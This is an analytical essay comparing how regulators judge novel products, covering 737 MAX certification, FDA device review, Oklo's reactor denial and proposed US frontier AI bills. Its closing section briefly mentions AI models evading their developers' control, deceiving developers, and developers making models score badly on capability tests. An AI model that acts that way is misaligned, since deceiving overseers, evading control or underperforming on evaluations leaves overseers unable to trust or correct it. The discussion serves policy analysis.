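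Boeing's demonstration that pilots could handle a badly set stabilizer assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so after nine seconds it would have moved about 2.4 degrees, four times as far. Boeing also reasoned that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the stabilizer after each.

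On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

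### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA originally kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing while understanding little about the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. A summary of the hazards reached the agency too late to influence the design.

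Courthouse News reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the 2016 redesign, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general's office found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

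### Was delegation to blame?

Delegation contributed to the failure. The international panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have produced a safer design. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegates, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four delegates knew about the 10-second simulator test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

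But Boeing's delegates had also asked the right questions. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that later caused both crashes. An FAA engineer working from the official documents would have been less likely to spot either problem, but the delegation system made it hard for the delegates to pass a warning on.

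Boeing's procedures required delegates to try to resolve difficult questions inside the unit first. The former delegate on the forum remembered being able to phone an FAA adviser under an older system of individual delegates, while the same conversation could take weeks of meetings under the ODA. That is one person's account, but it fits the panel's finding that layers of procedure could discourage delegates from raising concerns with the agency.

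Another explanation is that Boeing withheld what the FAA needed to know. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the significant increase in MCAS's power. The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" but conceded that the rules did not require it to report the 10-second test. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which suggests that the process itself let companies withhold too much.

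The rules for updating old designs made the problem worse. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but can leave the rest alone. The international panel found that Boeing had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but didn't adequately cover their combined effects. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737.

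Even a careful FAA engineer could have read Boeing's whole analysis of sensor failures and missed a danger that MCAS had made much worse. Boeing had studied what it considered the worst case, in which one angle sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not cover a single false reading, which could now trigger MCAS.

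Schedule pressure gave Boeing a motive to keep MCAS from attracting attention. It was racing to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests to save money. But other aircraft programmes have deadlines too, so pressure alone can't explain why this one failed. The evidence comes mainly from a report by the House committee's Democratic staff, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

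The FAA's lack of information seems to be the most important cause. It relied heavily on Boeing to point out what was new when deciding which findings to make itself rather than delegate. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The panel disagreed because the MAX version differed in important ways. Less delegation would have helped if it had led FAA engineers to investigate those differences, but probably not if they had only checked the papers Boeing gave them.

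### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the law:

- makes it illegal to put undue pressure on delegates or give them work that conflicts with their certification duties;
- requires manufacturers to run FAA-approved systems for managing safety risks;
- tells the FAA to revise its assumptions about how pilots respond to emergencies;
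- repeals two provisions of the 2018 law that had pushed the agency to certify aircraft faster.

The law also lets the FAA impose larger fines for undue pressure. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that in February 2021, two months after the law passed, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations. That is a trivial sum for a company of Boeing's size.

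Certification now takes much longer. The FAA certified the first MAX model about 13 months after its first flight. The largest, the MAX 10, first flew in June 2021, and the FAA did not clear it for airline service until October 20, 2026. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. The new law can't account for the whole delay, because Boeing also had to fix an engine anti-icing system that could overheat. A longer review is also not necessarily better, and a count of the dangerous assumptions that FAA engineers found and corrected would be more informative.

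Reform of the Changed Product Rule has been slower. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in a 2021 audit and still lists two of them online as open. One of the two is to update the rule to deal with new technology in existing designs, which was also the first subject of the international panel's recommendations.

A manufacturer can still influence safety checks when the regulator takes them back and does them itself. After the crashes, FAA staff ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

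### Who signs for each aircraft?

The FAA delegates the issuing of airworthiness certificates as well as design approval. Every finished aircraft needs its own certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

In September 2025 the FAA began comparing Boeing's inspectors with the government's by having them carry out the final checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two groups made similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, after what Walsh (2026) describes in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* as an eight-month safety review.

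The FAA's comparison is unusually direct evidence about delegation because both groups did the same job on the same production lines. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing the results, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. Inspecting a finished aircraft is also easier than judging a new design, since an inspector can check the aircraft against approved drawings. The similar findings therefore don't show that delegates would report a dangerous assumption in a design.

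Government inspectors can miss serious faults too. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it in place were missing. The FAA was issuing all the airworthiness certificates for the MAX then, so a government inspector had presumably cleared the aircraft. An inspector at the end of the production line can't easily see bolts behind a finished cabin wall. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, argues that because Boeing is doing the final checks again, inspectors can look for defects earlier in manufacturing. That is a sensible use of their time if the agency moves them there.

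The FAA also limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. It imposed the limit after the Alaska Airlines accident and had raised it from 38 to 47 by the summer of 2026.

### The case for keeping delegation

The international panel criticised how the FAA had certified MCAS, but it defended delegation in principle. Most aviation authorities use it, and it gives them expertise they lack. The panel also pointed to the industry's safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years.

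That record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general. But it is also due to pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and decades of improvements after earlier accidents. An average across the world's fleet also can't show that a particular new design is safe. The MAX, for example, crashed twice within two years of entering service.

A better argument for delegation is that having the FAA do all the checking would cause problems too. The agency would have to recruit thousands of engineers, presumably many from the companies it regulates, and they would gradually lose touch with the latest designs. They could also still make mistakes, since both FAA engineers and Boeing's delegates missed the weak assumption about the 787's battery.

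The FAA could delegate more selectively. The panel recommended that it become more directly involved in safety-critical areas, either by keeping the approvals for itself or by watching the work as it happens. In a 2020 internal survey, 43% of the FAA staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much. The FDA keeps more control when it uses outside reviewers, because it makes the final decision on every device they recommend.

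Selective delegation works only if the agency can recognise which findings are critical. The panel therefore wanted manufacturers to list every proposed change, however trivial, and describe how it connects to the rest of the aircraft, so that the FAA could decide for itself what to examine more closely. It also wanted delegates to be able to speak directly to FAA experts without fear of reprisal. Both measures would cost far less than hiring 10,000 new employees, and either might have alerted the FAA to MCAS before the first crash.

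## Does a more expert staff change how a regulator judges?

The FDA and the FAA employ far more specialists than California's motor vehicle department, yet all three agencies use proxies to judge novel products, so a shortage of experts can't be the only reason agencies use proxies. Expertise could still matter a great deal, because a specialist may choose a better proxy or notice when one has stopped working.

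The table compares the three agencies. Most of the FDA's figures come from its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* and cover its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. The agencies count different things, so some rows are only roughly comparable.

| | California DMV | FDA device centre | FAA aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | No published count. Costs from 2017 imply 1 to 1.5 full-time staff for 60 testing permits | 1,782 employees of all kinds in September 2025 | 24 engineers in the office overseeing Boeing, whose own unit had about 1,500 people |
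| Budget or fees | $3,275 per deployment application | $420 million in fees, and $683 million in review costs, in fiscal 2025 | An extra $1.8 billion to replace company delegates, by the FAA's 2019 estimate |
| Evidence demanded | Test miles, collision data and a description of the safety case | Comparison with an earlier device, or direct evidence of safety for new and high-risk types | Tests, calculations and inspections agreed in advance |
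| Usual proxy | Miles driven and the maker's certificates | Likeness to a predicate | Compliance with a list of requirements |
| Review time | 30 business days to check completeness and 30 to list deficiencies (2018 rules), with no limit on the decision | 139 days on average for 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024, including time spent waiting for makers | More than eight years for the Boeing 787 |
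| Refusals or withdrawals | Two companies lost driverless permits after approval | 45 refusals in 1,914 decisions on 510(k) submissions (fiscal 2025, preliminary) | Applicant cancelled one of 14 applications for electric air taxis |
| Power after approval | Suspend or revoke a permit and, since 2026, restrict the fleet's size, area or hours | Restrict sales, withdraw approval or seize illegal devices | Ground aircraft, limit production or take back delegated work |

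The biggest measurable difference is the time staff spend on each application. In fiscal 2025, FDA reviewers spent an average of 104 hours on a 510(k) submission and 717 hours on a request under De Novo, the route for new types of device. California's fee calculation implied 26 to 44 hours for a testing permit, though a deployment permit may take longer.

The last row of the table lists legal powers, which an agency may not fully use. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 further studies of those drugs but had completed only 26 five years later.

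### Four explanations for the proxies

Weak expertise explains part of California's approach, since the department couldn't write pass/fail criteria for a demonstration drive. But the FAA's specialists wrote a good safety requirement for the 787's battery and still accepted a poor test of whether the battery met it.

A second explanation, which applies to all three agencies, is that nobody can fully prove safety in advance. A robotics expert can't learn more from 50,000 crash-free miles than a licensing clerk can. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that management rules, which tell a company to follow a process, make most sense when companies differ too much for a single technical standard and the agency can't easily measure results. Driverless cars and aircraft software fit that description well, so a sensible regulator might check a company's processes even if it had plenty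 of experts.

There is some evidence that requiring companies to plan can work. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear found that US manufacturing plants in states with mandatory pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than plants in other states did. The plants reported their own releases, but Bennear at least had data on results as well as plans. A regulator that checks only whether a company has a plan can't tell whether the plan is working.

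An agency's legal duties often determine which proxy it uses, so the impossibility of proof doesn't explain every proxy. Reviewers can measure how often retinal screening software misses disease, but the FDA's rules for such software set no minimum score. The law is a better explanation for that, because Congress built the 510(k) route around comparison with an earlier device. California's legislature similarly specified several of the certificates that the state's motor vehicle department collects.

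Deadlines may affect how closely the FDA examines a submission. The agency collects fees from device makers in return for meeting targets, such as deciding 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 days of FDA review time. An official at the device centre, quoted by RAPS, described the current targets as "realistically as high as we can go". Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. For devices, the 90 days exclude the time a maker spends answering the agency's questions, which eases the pressure. The DMV relied on proxies even though it had no deadline for its final decision.

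The remaining explanation is fear of blame. In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the agency draws much of its power from its reputation with Congress, companies, doctors, scientists and patients. A bad approval can damage that reputation for years, so officials have reason to wait for more evidence. Waiting can damage it too, especially when patients organise, as AIDS activists did in the 1980s. Officials can cite a proxy to defend their decision, whether they approve or wait.

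Fear of blame is hard to test because it can explain both a refusal and a well-documented approval. California's approval of Cruise doesn't look like the decision of a frightened agency, but Cruise had signed a certificate that put some of the responsibility on the company. After the FDA fired many recent hires in February 2025, experts told RAPS that the remaining staff would become wary of controversial approvals. Senator Amy Klobuchar later pointed out that the FDA had approved only nine class III devices in the first quarter, the lowest quarterly total in ten years, RAPS reported. But the firings came halfway through that quarter. In all of 2025, the device centre authorised 124 novel devices, compared with 120 in 2024.

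The best explanation for why all three agencies use proxies is therefore that full proof is impossible, and they use different proxies largely because of the law. Expertise matters more in the next step, deciding whether the applicant's evidence is good enough.

### What the experts add

By September 2025, FDA reviewers had completed their first detailed review of 2,989 of that fiscal year's 510(k) submissions and had asked for more information on 1,976 of them (66%). The share was 74% for the main applications for class III devices. Specialists in subjects such as software, cybersecurity and sterility may work on a submission, from one to six or more depending on the device.

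A high number of questions doesn't prove that the questions are good, because some are trivial and some arise because the applicant sent an incomplete file. The FDA audits its letters and found that 87% of the deficiencies it raised in fiscal 2024 came with an explanation of their basis, above its target of 80%. Explanations make a letter easier to answer, but this percentage is also only a proxy for good judgment, since a reviewer can explain a minor point well and miss a dangerous one.

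Expertise also lets an agency write conditions that fit the product, as the FAA did for the 787's batteries and the FDA did for retinal software. California's department requires the same 50,000 miles in each testing phase for every ordinary driverless car, whether it will drive in a quiet suburb or the centre of San Francisco. An engineer might reasonably ask for fewer miles for the suburban car and, for the city car, a test of how it behaves around emergency vehicles.

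The most valuable skill is probably recognising a weak answer. Experts sometimes miss one, as with the 787's battery, and they can't spot one if the applicant leaves out the important facts, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. But in 2022, another expert agency noticed that an applicant had not answered its questions and refused the application.

### Oklo's missing accident analysis

In March 2020 the company Oklo asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, for permission to build and run a small reactor in Idaho called Aurora. The commission turned Oklo down almost 22 months later. Its *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the reasons in detail.

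Most of the trouble was over the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident the designers thought could plausibly happen, and over which parts of the reactor needed to meet the strictest safety standards. Oklo had developed new methods for deciding both. It concluded that Aurora could control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive material without any parts that had to meet those standards. If that was right, the reactor would be remarkably simple to make safe, but the NRC's staff wanted to know how Oklo had worked this out.

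The commission gave the company several chances to explain:

1. **June 2020.** The staff found major gaps in the application. They could have declined to accept it, but they invented a two-step review, with about five months to fill the gaps before the full review began.
2. **August to November 2020.** The staff held meetings, sent written questions and examined Oklo's internal documents. They concluded that the answers still weren't detailed enough.
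3. **December 2020.** Oklo asked for a pause.
4. **July 2021.** Oklo submitted two reports on its methods. The staff found that these described concepts rather than methods that someone else could repeat, and listed eight areas that needed more information.
5. **October 2021.** Oklo sent revised reports, which the staff said contained no substantive new information.

In the last round, Oklo proposed to fill one of the gaps by requiring users of its accident method to have an NRC-approved quality assurance programme. The staff replied that such a programme wouldn't by itself make the method specific enough to follow. They were refusing to accept quality assurance as a proxy for a well-specified method, because a company can have excellent quality control and still analyse the wrong accident.

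The NRC refused the application because Oklo hadn't supplied enough information for a review. It did not find that Aurora was unsafe, and it allowed the company to apply again. Oklo had some excuse. It told POWER that its application was the first of its kind that the NRC had accepted for an advanced reactor, and that everyone involved had a lot to learn. But the NRC's staff had been warning Oklo about the same two subjects since June 2020, and the company had chosen to discuss its methods with them only briefly before applying.

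Oklo later turned to the Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors for research and demonstration under federal law. Executive orders in May 2025 called for at least three prototypes to start up by July 4, 2026. In June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis for Aurora that covered possible accidents and safety controls, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). Oklo still plans to seek NRC licensing for commercial operation.

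The company also built a test reactor in Texas, which started up in August 2026, less than a year after work on the site began. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November. In October the NRC had adopted a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use data from such projects, but the commission still judges safety independently.

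This history shows that a refusal has less effect when another agency can authorise a similar project, particularly if that agency has orders to move quickly. It doesn't show that the NRC was wrong to refuse Oklo in 2022, because the test reactor is a different machine and the Department of Energy reviewed an analysis of Aurora that Oklo submitted years after the refusal. The new data may well help Oklo answer the NRC's old questions.

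### Why few refusals don't prove an agency is lax

The FDA refused only about 2.4% of the 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2025 that it had decided so far. This preliminary figure may rise, because difficult cases probably take longer. Even the final rate will exclude applicants who gave up.

The previous year's figures give an idea of how many do. Of the 3,657 submissions the FDA received in fiscal 2024, 3,131 had received a decision or were still waiting for one in September 2025. The other 526, or 14%, had closed without a decision. At least 340 of these had reached the stage at which the FDA gives its first detailed response. Some makers may have withdrawn for commercial reasons, but others presumably realised that they couldn't answer the agency's questions.

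Companies with especially weak products may never apply. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the testing that comes before the agency's decision. A company that expects to fail can save that money by dropping the product early, possibly before the agency learns of it.

An invented example shows how misleading a refusal rate can be. Suppose companies develop 100 products, of which 40 are unsafe, and each product goes through one of two agencies' systems:

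| | Strict agency | Lax agency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products that companies never submit | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe products withdrawn after questions | 8 | 0 |
| Unsafe products refused | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe products approved | 0 | 37 |
| Safe products approved | 60 | 60 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 2 of 62 (3%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |

Both agencies refuse 3% of the applications they decide, but the strict one keeps every unsafe product off the market. In reality, a strict agency would also deter some companies with safe products from applying, especially small ones that can't afford the tests.

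A small number of refusals doesn't prove that an agency is either lenient or strict. Better evidence would be how often its questions led a company to change a design or run a better test, and how often products it approved later turned out to be dangerous. The NRC's letter to Oklo is unusually helpful because it records the questions as well as the result. When a company quietly withdraws its application, outsiders rarely learn what the agency found.

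### What happened when the FDA lost staff

If expertise improves an agency's judgement, losing experts should make it worse. The FDA lost more than 4,400 people, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads*. The Trump administration dismissed some of them in February and April 2025, and many others retired or resigned.

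The device centre also seems to have lost about 21% of its staff. It reported 2,260 employees in 2024, and the FDA's report to Congress lists 1,782 in September 2025, although the two reports may count people differently. The centre left its staff total out of its 2025 annual report, and the health department wouldn't give MedTech Dive a number.

In the largest round of layoffs, on April 1, about 200 of the centre's staff lost their jobs, mostly in administration, communications and training rather than review, according to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*. The main review office spent only 1.7% less staff time on the fee-supported review programme in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. That figure is an average that includes the months before the cuts, so it understates how many people had gone by the end of the year.

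The usual measures of performance barely changed. Reviewers spent an average of 104 hours on a 510(k) submission, down from 106 the year before, and the centre met or remained on course for its review targets for fiscal 2025. The average total time to decide 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024 was 139 days, which missed the target of 124. But the FDA says it calculated that year's figure differently, and that the same method gives 139 to 147 days for 2020 to 2022.

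People who deal with the centre describe a decline that these figures wouldn't show. Lawyers told MedTech Dive that the FDA's deficiency letters had become less detailed, and that new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions halfway through an application. One company got advice on how to analyse its AI's performance, then found a year later that the agency expected something different. A current reviewer knew of several divisions that had lost all their team leaders to industry.

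These are anecdotes, mostly from people whom device makers pay to get products approved, and they would probably complain about a demanding reviewer too. Still, one would expect thinner letters and changed positions if experienced people left and the rest had to meet the same deadlines. The centre also published 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38, so applicants and new reviewers have fewer settled criteria to work from. The administration's wider push for deregulation may explain some of that fall.

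Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the FDA was still short-handed. A former official at the agency's device centre told MedTech Dive that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so someone who joins at the end of 2026 may not be fully trained until 2029.

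## What would current proposals ask an AI regulator to judge?

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. State laws on frontier models rely mainly on disclosure, and federal reviews are formally voluntary. Three bills in Congress and a draft that the AI developer Anthropic has circulated would give the government a way to block a model. The four proposals differ most in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

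### Rules that already apply

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document that explains how a company identifies and controls the worst risks of its models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish material about their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they don't, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

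Under a disclosure law, no official has to be satisfied that a model is safe. A company could describe its precautions honestly, follow them and still release a dangerous model because the precautions weren't good enough. States considered stricter bills, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that these failed, while modest bills that resembled what the industry was already doing became law.

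The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, though they don't need prior approval. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission plans to focus on whether companies that signed the code are following it, and has promised them "increased trust". The Commission is therefore likely to treat following the code as a proxy for having controlled the risk.

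The main federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary created it, and it has no statute of its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, and an executive order in 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A bill summarized by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on how much AI research its models do, which suggests that evaluators now depend on what the company agrees to share.

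These reviews may be less voluntary than they sound. The MONITOR Act, one of the new bills, would require approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a case in which the government stopped a model first and argued about it later, and he calls the method "terrible" and ad hoc. An informal approval process like this is even more open-ended than California's rule for driverless cars, which has a statute and an application form.

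The White House has also set a deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, under a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to the date, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

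### Four ways to block a model

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Lori Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Politico published Anthropic's draft in October, after the company showed it privately to congressional offices.

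| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a decision? | A plan to release an advanced model | Signs that a model is dangerous | Deployment inside or outside the company | An "imminent enumerated risk" |
| What must the model satisfy? | The approving regulator | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government | No standard, unless Commerce asks a court to block it |
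| Who evaluates it? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the company | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| Who has to persuade whom? | The developer needs approval | The government has to justify a block | The developer must meet the standards, and the government has to justify a block | Commerce has to persuade a federal court |
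| What if the agency does nothing? | The developer can't release the model | The release can go ahead | The release can probably go ahead if the model meets the standards | The release can go ahead |
| What happens to stronger state laws? | They stay | They stay | They stay | Federal law overrides most of those on frontier AI |

Only the MONITOR Act is approval regulation in the full sense. Under it, if the regulator is short of staff or can't decide, the model stays off the market, so delay hurts the developer. Under the other proposals, delay mostly helps the developer. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline to stop the agency from leaving an application undecided, while a law that lets the agency block a release needs a waiting period before release so that the agency has time to act.

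The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the four because it also covers how fast a company develops its models. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check. To limit capabilities, CAISI would have to choose a way to measure them, and developers would then have a reason to make their models score badly.

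The bill also includes an emergency power, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers could release models until July 2028 without meeting its standards.

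Congress has changed its approach to state law quickly. A Senate draft reported in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models, but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws alone.

### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophe?

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is no longer the current version, but it shows how Congress might word a safety test for AI. The test was whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both.

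This is a better test than California's "satisfy the department", because it states what the evaluator should compare. It resembles the FDA's test for medical devices. But a patient who takes the risk of a device usually gets the benefit too, whereas an AI-assisted attack could kill people who never used the model.

The bigger problem is the arithmetic. Suppose evaluators expect a model to save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research, and worry that it could help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million. These numbers are invented. The benefits outweigh the risk if the probability of the epidemic is below

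5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 2,000

The model passes easily if the probability of the event is one in 10,000, which gives 1,000 expected deaths, but fails if it is one in 1,000, which gives 10,000. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the result would depend mostly on the evaluator's assumptions. A developer could also improve its model's chances of passing by predicting larger benefits.

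The bill narrowed the question by defining catastrophic risk. It covered a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a single incident in which the model did one of the following:

- gave help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that wasn't publicly available;
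- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", a model could steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated thefts, for a total of $2 billion, without coming near it. The June draft didn't have this restriction, although the state laws did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June draft also didn't require companies to report a model's attempts to deceive its developer, while the July text requires them to report some of these attempts.

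The July bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It let the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise that number by regulation but gave no matching power to lower it. That seems backwards, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold will tend to exempt more dangerous models over time. Training compute is convenient because a company can calculate it before testing anything, but it is a proxy for how much the company spent rather than for what the model can do.

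### Proving danger to a court

Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same numbers, 50 people or $1 billion, but for a different purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

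Commerce couldn't then block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. A judge would presumably consider that anyway when deciding whether the risk was real, but the wording still favours the developer.

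The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose testers find that a model can provide detailed information about dangerous viruses, and the developer says its safeguards will prevent misuse but won't show the testers how those safeguards work. A licensing agency could refuse the model because the developer hadn't shown that it was safe, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with Oklo's reactor. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would instead have to prove an imminent danger using information that the developer held.

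Anthropic has defended the general idea. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit it. He also promised to revise the section on state laws.

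The fear of abuse is reasonable. An official with open-ended power to block models could use it to punish a company for its politics, and a court is the obvious check. Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft, which he calls the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. But a court doesn't have to review a block before it takes effect. Cimino compared the proposal to the law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz replied that even under that law, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the other side. Congress could let Commerce halt a model for, say, ten days and require it to persuade a judge before extending the halt. A developer with a safe model would lose ten days of sales, a small loss compared with the harm these bills are meant to prevent.

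### Who tests the models, and who pays?

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that evaluate developers so that the government doesn't have to test every model itself. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard.

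The July FRONTIER text required two kinds of outside check. Every "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, had to hire an auditor each year to check that it was following its own safety framework. For "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed verification organisation also had to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The first check is much easier, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the right tests.

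To get a licence, an organisation had to show it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that "every element" of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the organisation assessed reached an acceptable level of risk. The government would still face an open question, but it would be judging whether a method for assessing models was good enough rather than whether a model was safe. California's plan for outside testers of driverless cars failed because of the same problem. The July bill at least provided for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licences.

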